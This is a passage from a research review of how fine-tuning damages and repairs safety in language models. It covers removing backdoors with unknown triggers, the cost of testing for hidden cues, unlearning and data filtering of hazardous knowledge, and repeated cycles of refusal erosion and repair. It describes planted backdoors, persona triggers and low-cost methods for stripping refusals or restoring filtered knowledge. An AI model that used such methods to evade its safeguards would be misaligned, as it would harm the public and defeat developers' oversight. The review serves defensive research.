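Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, show more directly how much knowing the trigger helps. They planted backdoors in Llama and Qwen models with 50 updates. The triggers were odd three-word phrases, and the behaviours included switching to French or writing in capitals. To remove one backdoor, they trained for 20 updates on text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. The ratio of removal updates to planting updates was therefore 0.4. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers removed none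 of the backdoors, so the experiment gives no finite ratio for a developer who has only clean data and doesn't know the trigger.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped it from switching to French, but training it to ignore the trigger for the phrase "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French backdoor.

This suggests a way to try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A defender can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it in the hope that the unknown one goes too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on a Qwen3-8B model trained to use tools such as email and banking services. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After they removed the second one, the original worked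 less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

That is a good result for a defender who starts with no information, but a few of the original backdoors survived. The researchers could tell which ones because they had planted them all and knew the triggers. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't test whether the backdoor was gone.

Looking inside the model doesn't fully solve this either. In one example that Huang, Puri and colleagues examined, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers after the harmful action had gone. A developer who found such traces would still have to work out whether they could produce bad behaviour.

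### Why checking can cost more than repairing

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of test prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, a tester needs about

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

answers. If a share f of the prompts contains the cue, and the model misbehaves on a share r of those, then p = f × r. The table uses two rates from the experiments on GPT-4o: 25% for the mixture with 90% insecure code, and 0.41% for the model after 10,000 good examples.

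| Misbehaviour with the cue | Answers needed if every prompt has the cue | Answers needed if 1 prompt in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 12,000 |
| 0.41% | 730 | 730,000 |

When the cue was known, 200 examples were enough for Gautam and colleagues to repair the model, and grading a few hundred answers would check the repair reasonably well. If the cue is unknown and appears in one prompt in a thousand, the check takes between 12,000 and 730,000 answers. Grading an answer and training on an example take different amounts of work, but the difference in numbers is large enough that the check would often take more work than the repair.

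These figures are also for a judge that never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, 730,000 answers produce about 730 false alarms and three real ones, and someone has to sort them. Agentic tests take still more work, because each result requires a whole task instead of a short answer.

A company could still afford 12,000 short answers. A cue that never occurs in the test is a harder problem, because f is then zero and no number of answers will find the fault. Guessing cues is unreliable too, because a prompt that forbids the behaviour can trigger it, and few testers would suspect that. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the answer format from the training data, the models called themselves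 Hitler nearly every time they were given that instruction, and quite often when they were told never to adopt unexpected characters.

The search is much easier for a developer who still has the data that caused the damage. They can rewrite the standard questions to match the format and subject of each part of the data, as Dubiński and colleagues did with code and fish. This probably finds most accidental faults of the kind described here, and it takes little work if the data has only a few distinct parts. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model without access to the earlier data can't do this.

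Developers can't replace such tests by checking the training examples for bad behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models only on answers that were appropriate in their own context. The models then behaved the same way in contexts where it was wrong. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% in tests on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% in tests on privacy. Repair data also consists of good answers, so developers can't assume that a repair is harmless in every context and have to test the model again afterwards.

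## Evidence on harmful knowledge that remains under restored refusals

A repaired model that refuses all harmful requests may still know how to answer them. How much help it could give depends on its *willingness* (how readily it complies) and its *ability* (how useful its answers are when it does). Refusal training mostly changes willingness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge during *pretraining*, the training that produces a base model. So even a safe model that was never damaged holds harmful knowledge.

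This means that harmful knowledge in a repaired model doesn't by itself show that the repair failed. What counts is how much the drift added. Let A₀ be the model's ability at harmful tasks before the drift, A₁ its ability after the drift and A₂ its ability after the repair, all measured with refusals out of the way. Then

added by the drift = A₁ − A₀

left after the repair = A₂ − A₀

The few-example repair studies measured refusals and general ability but not A₂, so the evidence on A₂ is indirect. It comes from research on how much ability fine-tuning adds and how hard it is to remove knowledge from a model.

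### How much ability fine-tuning adds

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download and change its weights. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

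Extra reinforcement learning cut the released model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without hurting its general ability. Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, which Wallace and colleagues attribute mostly to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

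The cybersecurity results measure ability more cleanly, because the original model never refused those tests. Training on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on professional-level ones slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, the fine-tuned model completed no tasks without hints. A₁ − A₀ was therefore close to zero on these tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's label for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

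The gain may have been small because gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Later training added far more hacking ability to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, solved 81%, even though Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

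The removed material therefore accounts for 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest came from training that Moonshot chose to keep, perhaps including general programming. So a developer can add a lot of harmful ability through its own updates without weakening the model's refusals, and a test of refusals would not detect it.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a subject that its developer left out of the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that predict protein sequences instead of text, and excluded all viral proteins. Fine-tuning on those proteins restored almost all of the missing performance. This cost at most $79 in computing time for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

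The erosion experiments described earlier used far less training than Moonshot did, and most used general or harmless material. A hundred harmful examples can make a model comply, but they contain few facts it didn't already have. The drift in those experiments probably added little harmful ability, though nobody measured this directly.

### Deleting knowledge after training

If drift has added harmful knowledge to a model, training it on a few refusals is unlikely to remove that knowledge. This repair is as superficial as the damage, so the knowledge survives it, much as the refusal signal survives in a damaged model. Learned habits can also persist. GPT-4o still wrote some insecure code after it was repaired with training on health advice.

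*Unlearning* is training meant to delete knowledge. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal states towards a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and leaves them alone otherwise. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether such methods delete facts or only hide them. If θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer to a question, deletion requires

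I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the new weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on 628 of them and asked it about 157 others. Since the 628 facts give no clue to the 157, any correct answers beyond guesswork must come from knowledge still in the weights. They calculated

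recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods they tried. The methods had mostly hidden the facts.

The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, so accuracy was also below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model could reach without ever seeing the birth years. With the third method, RMU, most of the facts came back. Knowledge that drift adds may therefore be easier to delete than knowledge from pretraining, which would help a developer trying to undo the drift. But this is one data set of arbitrary facts, and a skill such as hacking may behave differently.

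Later studies mostly confirm that unlearned knowledge returns. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after unlearning with RMU, and 30 points after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other methods appeared more resistant only because they had badly damaged the model's general behaviour. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge eventually returned with every method it tested, and that the methods differed only in how long this took.

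Retraining can restore deleted facts even if the training data doesn't cover them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on biology also brought back deleted knowledge of cybersecurity, although unrelated data brought back nothing. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless questions about other people or things brought back deleted material if they had the same form as that material. An ordinary update could therefore undo the deletion by accident, much as harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals.

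*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method changes how training calculates each update to a weight matrix. After retraining on a tenth of the deleted material, the best version revealed little more of it than a model never trained on it. The test was small, and *Distance Is Not Enough* suggests that longer retraining might have changed the outcome.

Developers can also make deletion more durable by using more compute. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an unlearned model, adds random noise to a copy of its weights and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. Noise that disrupts the copy more makes the deleted knowledge harder to bring back, but the copy then takes longer to recover its other abilities.

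### Never teaching the knowledge

A developer can instead remove the unwanted subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

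O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

Other experiments find filtering much less durable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared ordinary filtering with three alternatives: adding RMU afterwards, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, and actively training against medical text throughout pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

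| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents and training against medicine | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Document filtering lasted for only 100,000 training tokens in the largest model here, about 3,000 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The models here were smaller, and they were tested on predicting medical articles, which a model can get better at partly by picking up their style. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions instead. One can therefore conclude little from the number of tokens without also knowing the test.

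Training against medicine throughout pretraining was the most durable method and needed only one extra update for every 50 ordinary ones. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the model for longer, the method lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

Rathi and Radford (2026) also compared filtering with unlearning in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it hardly knows. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without a noticeable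 increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So missing knowledge doesn't prevent a developer from restoring refusals, but the type of filtering can affect how well the model limits them to the intended subject.

#### What each approach costs

Refusals take very little training to damage or repair, but durably removing knowledge takes far more training than teaching it again. Maiwald and colleagues take the *Deep Ignorance* result to mean that about 305 million tokens are enough to restore the missing knowledge. If so, a developer who decides to remove it only after pretraining, and has to start again with 550 billion tokens, needs about 1,800 times as much training as restoring it takes. A developer who plans ahead only has to add the filtering, which takes 0.83% of training compute. That equals about 4.6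 billion tokens of training, or about 15 times as much as restoring the knowledge. Unlearning takes much less work than pretraining again, but the knowledge usually comes back.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the most durable of these defences, would cost less than $100 in computing. This estimate excludes the cost of finding suitable data and hiring someone who knows how to use it, which may be the larger obstacle for many attackers. The cost of recovering the filtered knowledge also rose with model size in their experiments, so filtering might protect much larger models better.

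None of these filtering methods can repair a model that has already drifted. If the drift added dangerous knowledge, the developer's surest remedy is to go back to a version from before the drift.

### When the remaining knowledge matters

One could argue that no repair is complete while the model still knows how to cause harm. By that standard the original model was never safe either, so the argument is really against relying on refusals at all. A repair that brings A₂ back to A₀ has restored what was there before. If the drift added ability and the repair left it in place, the model is more dangerous than it was, even with the same attack success rate. A simple way to see this is

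harmful help ≈ willingness × ability

Extra harmful ability changes little while a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, but it matters once the model becomes more willing to comply, and restored refusals may be easy to lose. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model that had gained its safety through late fine-tuning was fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations. Its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had its developer's standard safety training, scored 0.12 after the same treatment. The experiment didn't involve a repaired model, but safety restored by adding a few examples at the end of training could be similarly fragile.

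When a model's weights are open, anyone with modest skills can remove its refusals, so what the model can do matters much more than how it behaves on release. Repairing the official version doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and the developer can't recall them. Filtering the training data helps, but only with knowledge that the attacker can't supply. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training reduced this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

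A provider that keeps the weights private has more options. It can replace a faulty version for everyone at once and run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, though Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found ways to bypass those too with few resources. It can also control who gets the knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters that keep subjects such as virology in separate modules. Switching a module off makes the model behave much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out, so a provider could leave virology on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else. If refusals then eroded in the public version, the model would answer virology questions but know little about the subject.

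## Theory and repeated rounds of damage and repair

A developer who often updates a model may have to restore its refusals many times, so it matters whether later repairs get easier or harder and whether a repaired model loses its refusals again sooner. Two theories of fine-tuning are relevant here, and one group of researchers has damaged and repaired the same model five times in a row.

### Why a model might return to its pretraining behaviour

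*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a known link between prediction and data compression. A program that gives a piece of text probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Adding up these bits over a data set gives the training loss, apart from the choice of unit, so training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text.

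They treat pretraining and safety training as one compression job for a model of limited size. The pretraining data is far larger, so compressing it well saves far more bits, and the safety data gets whatever capacity is left. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the safety data, and suppose someone adds a small amount of new data. By their theorem, up to a constant factor,

|D₁| × (change in fit to D₁) ≈ |D₂| × (change in fit to D₂)

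where |D| is the size of a data set. Two springs joined end to end follow the same rule: under one pull, the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one a lot. Ji and colleagues therefore call the property *elasticity*. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, new data that shifts the fit to pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token shifts the fit to the safety data by roughly one bit.

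A shorter argument leads to almost the same result. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the total loss, |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂. Near a minimum, a small step in any direction hardly changes the total, so

ΔL₂ ≈ −(|D₁| ÷ |D₂|) × ΔL₁

and a tiny gain on pretraining text can come with a large loss on the safety data. The minus sign is a problem for the published theorem, which has both fits moving in the same direction. That can't happen at a minimum, and the proof drops a term about as large as its own result. The ratio of sizes, which carries the argument, survives the correction.

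The theorem also treats all the data as one mixture, regardless of training order, but in practice the order matters a great deal. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, 120 good examples at the end improved its behaviour more than 600 mixed in with the code. A developer therefore can't use elasticity to predict how many examples will damage or repair a model.

It does suggest that refusals should be easier to erode than to restore, because a base model rarely refuses anything and eroding refusals moves a model back towards its pretraining behaviour. Emergent misalignment is probably easier to repair than to cause, since most pretraining text isn't malicious. This fits the rough pattern in the experiments. In the most careful counts for refusals, repair took about as much training as damage, while OpenAI repaired GPT-4o with a fraction of the training that had misaligned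 it.

### Tests of elasticity

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models for a single pass and saved a copy of each model after each third of the data. They then trained each copy on answers from the same model's other two copies. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three data sets and three pairs of copies.

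The gap varied a lot. Between the first and last copies trained on safety data, the loss for going back was lower than the loss for going forward by 1% in Llama-2-7B (0.2845 against 0.2883) and by 16% in Llama 3 8B (0.2277 against 0.2709). These losses come from different texts, though, and an early copy's answers may be easier to predict. The losses also don't measure how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour.

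The other main experiment more closely resembles the erosion of safety behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. In every case the fall was steep at first and then levelled off, as expected if the model was approaching its pretraining behaviour.

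Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the early fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in models with more pretraining. If the trend with size continues, the largest commercial models would lose their safety training fastest. The only evidence above 13 billion weights is from a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, which showed the same elasticity in a test with film reviews instead of harmful requests.

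The film review experiments also show elasticity outside safety behaviour. Models that had learned to write positive reviews reverted quickly when trained on negative ones, and models that had learned negative reviews first reverted just as readily when trained on positive ones.

None of these models was repaired after the damage. Ji and colleagues compare erosion with the original safety training, so their results don't show how much effort restoration takes relative to erosion.

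### Two forces in each update

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues follow a model from one update to the next. Their *alignment score* is the average probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. For refusals, this score is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR).

In the simplest version of the theory, a model answers a harmful request by picking from a list of possible answers. Let p be the probability that it picks a safe one. When it does, it picks safe answer i with probability aᵢ, and when it doesn't, it picks unsafe answer i with probability bᵢ. Let dᵢ be the share of answer i in the new training data. One update with learning rate η then changes p by

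Δp = η × p(1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) dᵢ

rebound force = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the model is safe half the time and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes completely safe or completely unsafe. The driving force is positive if the training data resembles the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones.

The rebound force depends on how narrow the model's range of answers is. A sum of squares such as Σ aᵢ² equals 1 if the model always gives the same safe answer and 0.25 if it gives four safe answers equally often. The force is usually negative in a safe model and positive in an unsafe one, so it usually pushes against whichever kind of answer is more common.

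In this example, a model always gives the same refusal when it responds safely, and gives four different answers equally often when it responds unsafely. The new data consists of either that refusal or those four unsafe answers. The last column gives the change in p per unit of learning rate.

| Safe answers now | New data | p(1 − p) | Driving | Rebound | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | unsafe | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.875 | −0.101 |
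| 90% | safe | 0.09 | +1.00 | −0.875 | +0.011 |
| 10% | safe | 0.09 | +1.00 | +0.125 | +0.101 |
| 10% | unsafe | 0.09 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.011 |

When 90% of a model's answers are safe, unsafe data moves it nine times as far as safe data does, and the ratio is reversed when only 10% are safe. Huang and colleagues call both states unstable in the sense that training can pull a model out of either one more easily than it can push it further in. The rebound force acts only during training, so the model doesn't drift by itself. If the new data matched the model's own mix of answers, the effects of the safe and unsafe data would cancel.

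#### What the formula implies for the cost ratio

The two directions mirror each other, so in this example falling from 90% to 10% safe takes exactly as many updates as climbing back. Repair takes more updates than damage if the developer wants a nearly perfect record. Under the formula, climbing from 25% to 99% safe takes 12 times as many updates as falling from 99% to 25%, and almost nine tenths of the updates in that climb are needed to get from 90% to 99%.

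Real repairs are much faster than the simple formula predicts. After 25 damaging updates, Guo and colleagues' models answered most harmful requests, and ten repair updates brought their attack success rate (ASR) back to zero. The formula therefore leaves out something important, and there are two obvious candidates.

A model's answers share the same weights, and the full theory accounts for this with a *kernel*, a matrix that measures how far an update on one piece of text carries over to another. The simple version sets the kernel to the identity matrix, so nothing carries over. In the full version, training on a single refusal can make many other refusals more probable, which fits the low-rank explanation of one-example repair. The full version also gives more weight to the early tokens of an answer, in line with the finding that refusals depend mainly on their opening words.

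The other candidate is the optimizer. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which small gradients produce small steps. Huang and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments, a common optimizer that rescales each step, so the last part of the climb slows less. They describe the experiments as a check on the theory's qualitative predictions, since nobody can measure these forces directly in a large model.

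### Training, reversing and training again

Huang and colleagues trained the models in three stages. In the safety experiments, they trained on safe answers, then unsafe answers, then the safe ones again. For emergent misalignment, they used bad advice, then good advice, then the bad advice again. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which had no earlier safety training to confuse the results, and added Qwen3-8B for the experiments on bad advice and film reviews. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and they ran each experiment three times.

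Safe models soon returned to their starting level when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models lost most of their bad behaviour after a few updates on good advice. The length of the first stage made little difference to how fast either reversal happened. Longer safety training therefore gave no lasting protection, much as 10,000 extra safety examples did not protect Guo and colleagues' models from full fine-tuning.

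#### Narrow refusals wear off faster

According to the theory, a model whose safe answers are all alike should rebound more strongly. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the HEx-PHI requests:

- the same sentence every time ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.")
- one of ten similar sentences
- ordinary refusals written by another model
- those refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical.

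Models trained on the more varied answers became safer. When the researchers then trained both groups on unsafe answers, the models with narrow refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The same happened when they trained the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions not aimed at refusals. The researchers tested the models on the full set of HEx-PHI requests, which they had also used in training, so the results are stronger evidence of how well refusals last on familiar requests than on new ones.

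The theory predicts that the one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot* will wear off quickly under further training, because it uses the narrowest possible data. The repair might last longer because the damaged models had already been through their developers' varied safety training. Fine-tuning the repaired models on Alpaca would be an easy way to test this, but the paper reports no such test.

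### Why quick repair and quick relapse go together

Huang and colleagues started the third stage with models whose test scores had returned to the original level. The models still relearned the behaviour faster after a longer first stage. Huang and colleagues call this effect, mentioned at the start, *rehearsal priming*.

The formula shows how two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. Suppose both give safe answers 20% of the time and divide their unsafe answers evenly among four different responses. The first model also divides its safe answers evenly among four responses. The second, which has had safety training before, uses one refusal for 70% of its safe answers and three others for 10% each. Both are then trained on the refusal that the second model uses most.

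| Earlier safety training | Safe answers now | Driving | Rebound | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | +0.25 | +0.150 | +0.064 |
| Yes | 20% | +0.70 | +0.096 | +0.127 |

The second model learns twice as fast. An ASR test can't be used to distinguish the two models because it measures only how often a model gives a safe answer, not which safe answer it gives.

Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace in Gemma-2-2B by measuring, after the reversal, the probability the model assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. After a first stage of 128 updates, the tokens of those answers were on average 1.26 times as probable as in the original model. After 1,024 updates, the factor was 1.40. Part of this increase over the original model may come from the reversal, which also exposed the model to more text of this kind. The rise from 1.26 to 1.40 is better evidence of a trace,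 because both figures come from models that had been through the reversal. For bad advice, the factor also stayed above 1, but it didn't grow steadily with the length of the first stage.

A commercial model's long safety training leaves traces that make the first repair quick, but the damage also leaves traces, which make relapse quick. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few updates on bad advice brought the full misalignment back after the repair. Quick repair is therefore partly a sign that traces of earlier training persist, which also makes the repaired model fragile.

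The ratio of repair examples to harmful examples can hide this. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 harmful examples break a model the first time and ten safety examples repair it, and that the second time 20 harmful examples break it and two safety examples repair it. The ratio is 0.1 in both rounds, but harmful data arriving at a constant rate now breaks the model five times as often, and someone has to notice each time it breaks.

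The evidence for quick relapse is weakest for misalignment. Starting scores had to match within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, but only within three points for misalignment, because that test had just 44 questions. Under the theory's formula, when misalignment is rare, the speed of relearning is roughly proportional to how common it already is. A model that starts at 4% would therefore pick up bad behaviour about four times as fast as one that starts at 1%, even without any hidden trace. The safety and film review results are less open to this objection, and they show the same pattern.

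*DANGERLENS* and the corrected experiment by Rao and colleagues, both described earlier, point the same way.

### Thirteen harmful examples and 950 safe ones

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods for damage and for repair. Their damage set has 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal. The 13 damaging examples mentioned at the start were one question from each category, used to train with LoRA. For repair, they sampled 500 examples from hh-rlhf and 950 from safe-rlhf, both public collections.

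Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest damaging set but never tried a smaller repair set, so dividing 950 by 13 to get a repair-to-damage ratio of 73 would be misleading. Since every run made five passes over its data, the full sets give ratios of 1.3 and 2.4. Those ratios reflect the set sizes the researchers chose and don't show how much repair data a model needs.

The results are more useful for comparing methods. The most effective way to do damage was *odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

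loss = (ordinary loss on the preferred answer) + λ × (penalty if the rejected answer has higher odds)

Across four models, ORPO raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 29% to 75%. It was also the only one of the six methods that broke Gemma-2-9B, raising its ASR from 2% to 80%. Full fine-tuning, tested separately, raised Gemma's ASR to 51%.

DPO, the best repair method overall, did little damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this contrast comes from the data. The damage dataset pairs explicit harmful answers with refusals that all look alike, so imitating the harmful answers works well. In the repair datasets, the preferred answer is only less harmful than the rejected one and takes many forms. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so it is less likely to copy surface details. The ranking may also depend on the settings, since the preference methods used a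 lower learning rate than the supervised ones.

The table gives the ASR in per cent for repairs with the 950 examples. The original rates were 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2% for Gemma. IA3 trains only a few scaling factors. The repaired rates are approximate because they combine the published damage scores with rounded changes.

| Model and damage method | After damage | LoRA repair | ORPO repair | DPO repair |
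|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoRA | 74 | 43 | 42 | 74 |
| Llama, ORPO | 76 | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Llama, DPO | 41 | 46 | 39 | 4 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 9 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemma, IA3 | 2 | 11 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 80 | 44 | 44 | 41 |

DPO's effect on Llama depended on how the model had been damaged. It brought the model damaged with ORPO down to about zero, far below its original 35%, but did nothing for the one damaged with LoRA. A developer who gets a model from someone else usually doesn't know how it was damaged, and so can't predict which result to expect.

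Repair also made some models less safe. IA3 had not damaged Gemma's safety at all, but repair with ORPO then made it answer about 42% of the harmful requests. This is probably because many preferred answers in the repair data are not refusals, so a model that already refuses nearly everything may learn from them to answer more. A developer who repairs a model without first testing whether it needs repair could therefore make it less safe.

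Gemma's safety behaviour broke down only once, and none of the repairs restored it. The best repair left Gemma answering about 41% of the harmful requests, twenty times its original rate. Resistance to damage evidently doesn't make a model easier to restore once damaged.

Repair reduced general ability more than damage did. On four tests of knowledge, maths, reading and common sense, ORPO damage lowered the average score of the four models by about one point out of 100. DPO repair lowered Llama's score by 4 to 12 points (about 8 on average), though Gemma's fell by only about one. The largest drop came with the smaller repair collection, when LoRA repair took a Llama model damaged with IA3 from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the model no longer following the required answer format, so not all of the decline is lost knowledge. They also didn't count refusals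 of harmless requests, so an ASR of zero after DPO could partly reflect a model that refuses too much.

### Five rounds on the same model

Zhang and colleagues then damaged and repaired Llama-3.1-8B five times, using ORPO for both. After each stage they merged the trained LoRA matrices into the model and trained new ones for the next stage, so every earlier change stayed in the weights.

With the 950-example set, repair worked well at first. Over the rounds, however, the same amount of training had less effect for both damage and repair. The ASR after each damage stage drifted down, and the ASR after each repair drifted up. General ability also fell a little.

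The smaller repair set did worse, cutting the ASR from 74% to only 63% in the first round. In later rounds neither damage nor repair changed the ASR much, and it settled at about 77%, so the model had become hard to change while it was still unsafe.

The two repair collections differ from the damage set in content, which might explain why the repairs fell short. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repaired the model with the damage set itself, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This repair was the most effective of the three, but the process was still not reversible. The ASR after damage kept falling and the ASR after repair kept rising, until both levelled off.

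This may not contradict rehearsal priming, which should make each behaviour quicker to learn the second time, because the two groups measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured how fast a model changes from a matched starting point, while Zhang and colleagues measured where it ends up after a fixed amount of training. A model could change faster in the early updates of round five than in those of round one and still end up at a less extreme level. Nobody has measured both in the same experiment, so this explanation remains a guess.

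The methods differ too. Huang and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights at very low learning rates, while Zhang and colleagues stacked one LoRA change on another. The model's loss of general ability suggests that the stacked changes were also degrading it, an effect the theory doesn't cover. The five rounds used one model and one method, so the results might differ with another combination.

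### Which of these results are hysteresis

A repaired model shows hysteresis only if it scores the same as an undamaged one on ordinary tests. The quick return of emergent misalignment in Huang and colleagues' experiments fits this criterion best, though some doubt remains because the scores were only loosely matched. Their safety experiments show the same dependence on history in a model that has lost its safety training, where it helps the developer by speeding up the repair.

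The higher probability of first-stage answers is a trace inside the model, like the raised "toxic persona" signal in the repaired GPT-4o. It counts as hysteresis only if it changes the model's later behaviour, and the faster relearning suggests that it does.

Over the five rounds, the model scored visibly worse after each repair than after the one before. The damage accumulated, but a developer could have tracked it with an ordinary test. This is a practical reason to return to a version saved before the drift instead of repeatedly repairing the same weights.

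Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 13 billion weights. Huang and colleagues derived their two forces for supervised fine-tuning on limited data and say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale. Ji and colleagues tried DPO for the reversal, and Zhang and colleagues used DPO and ORPO throughout. None of these studies used the reinforcement learning that commercial developers rely on.

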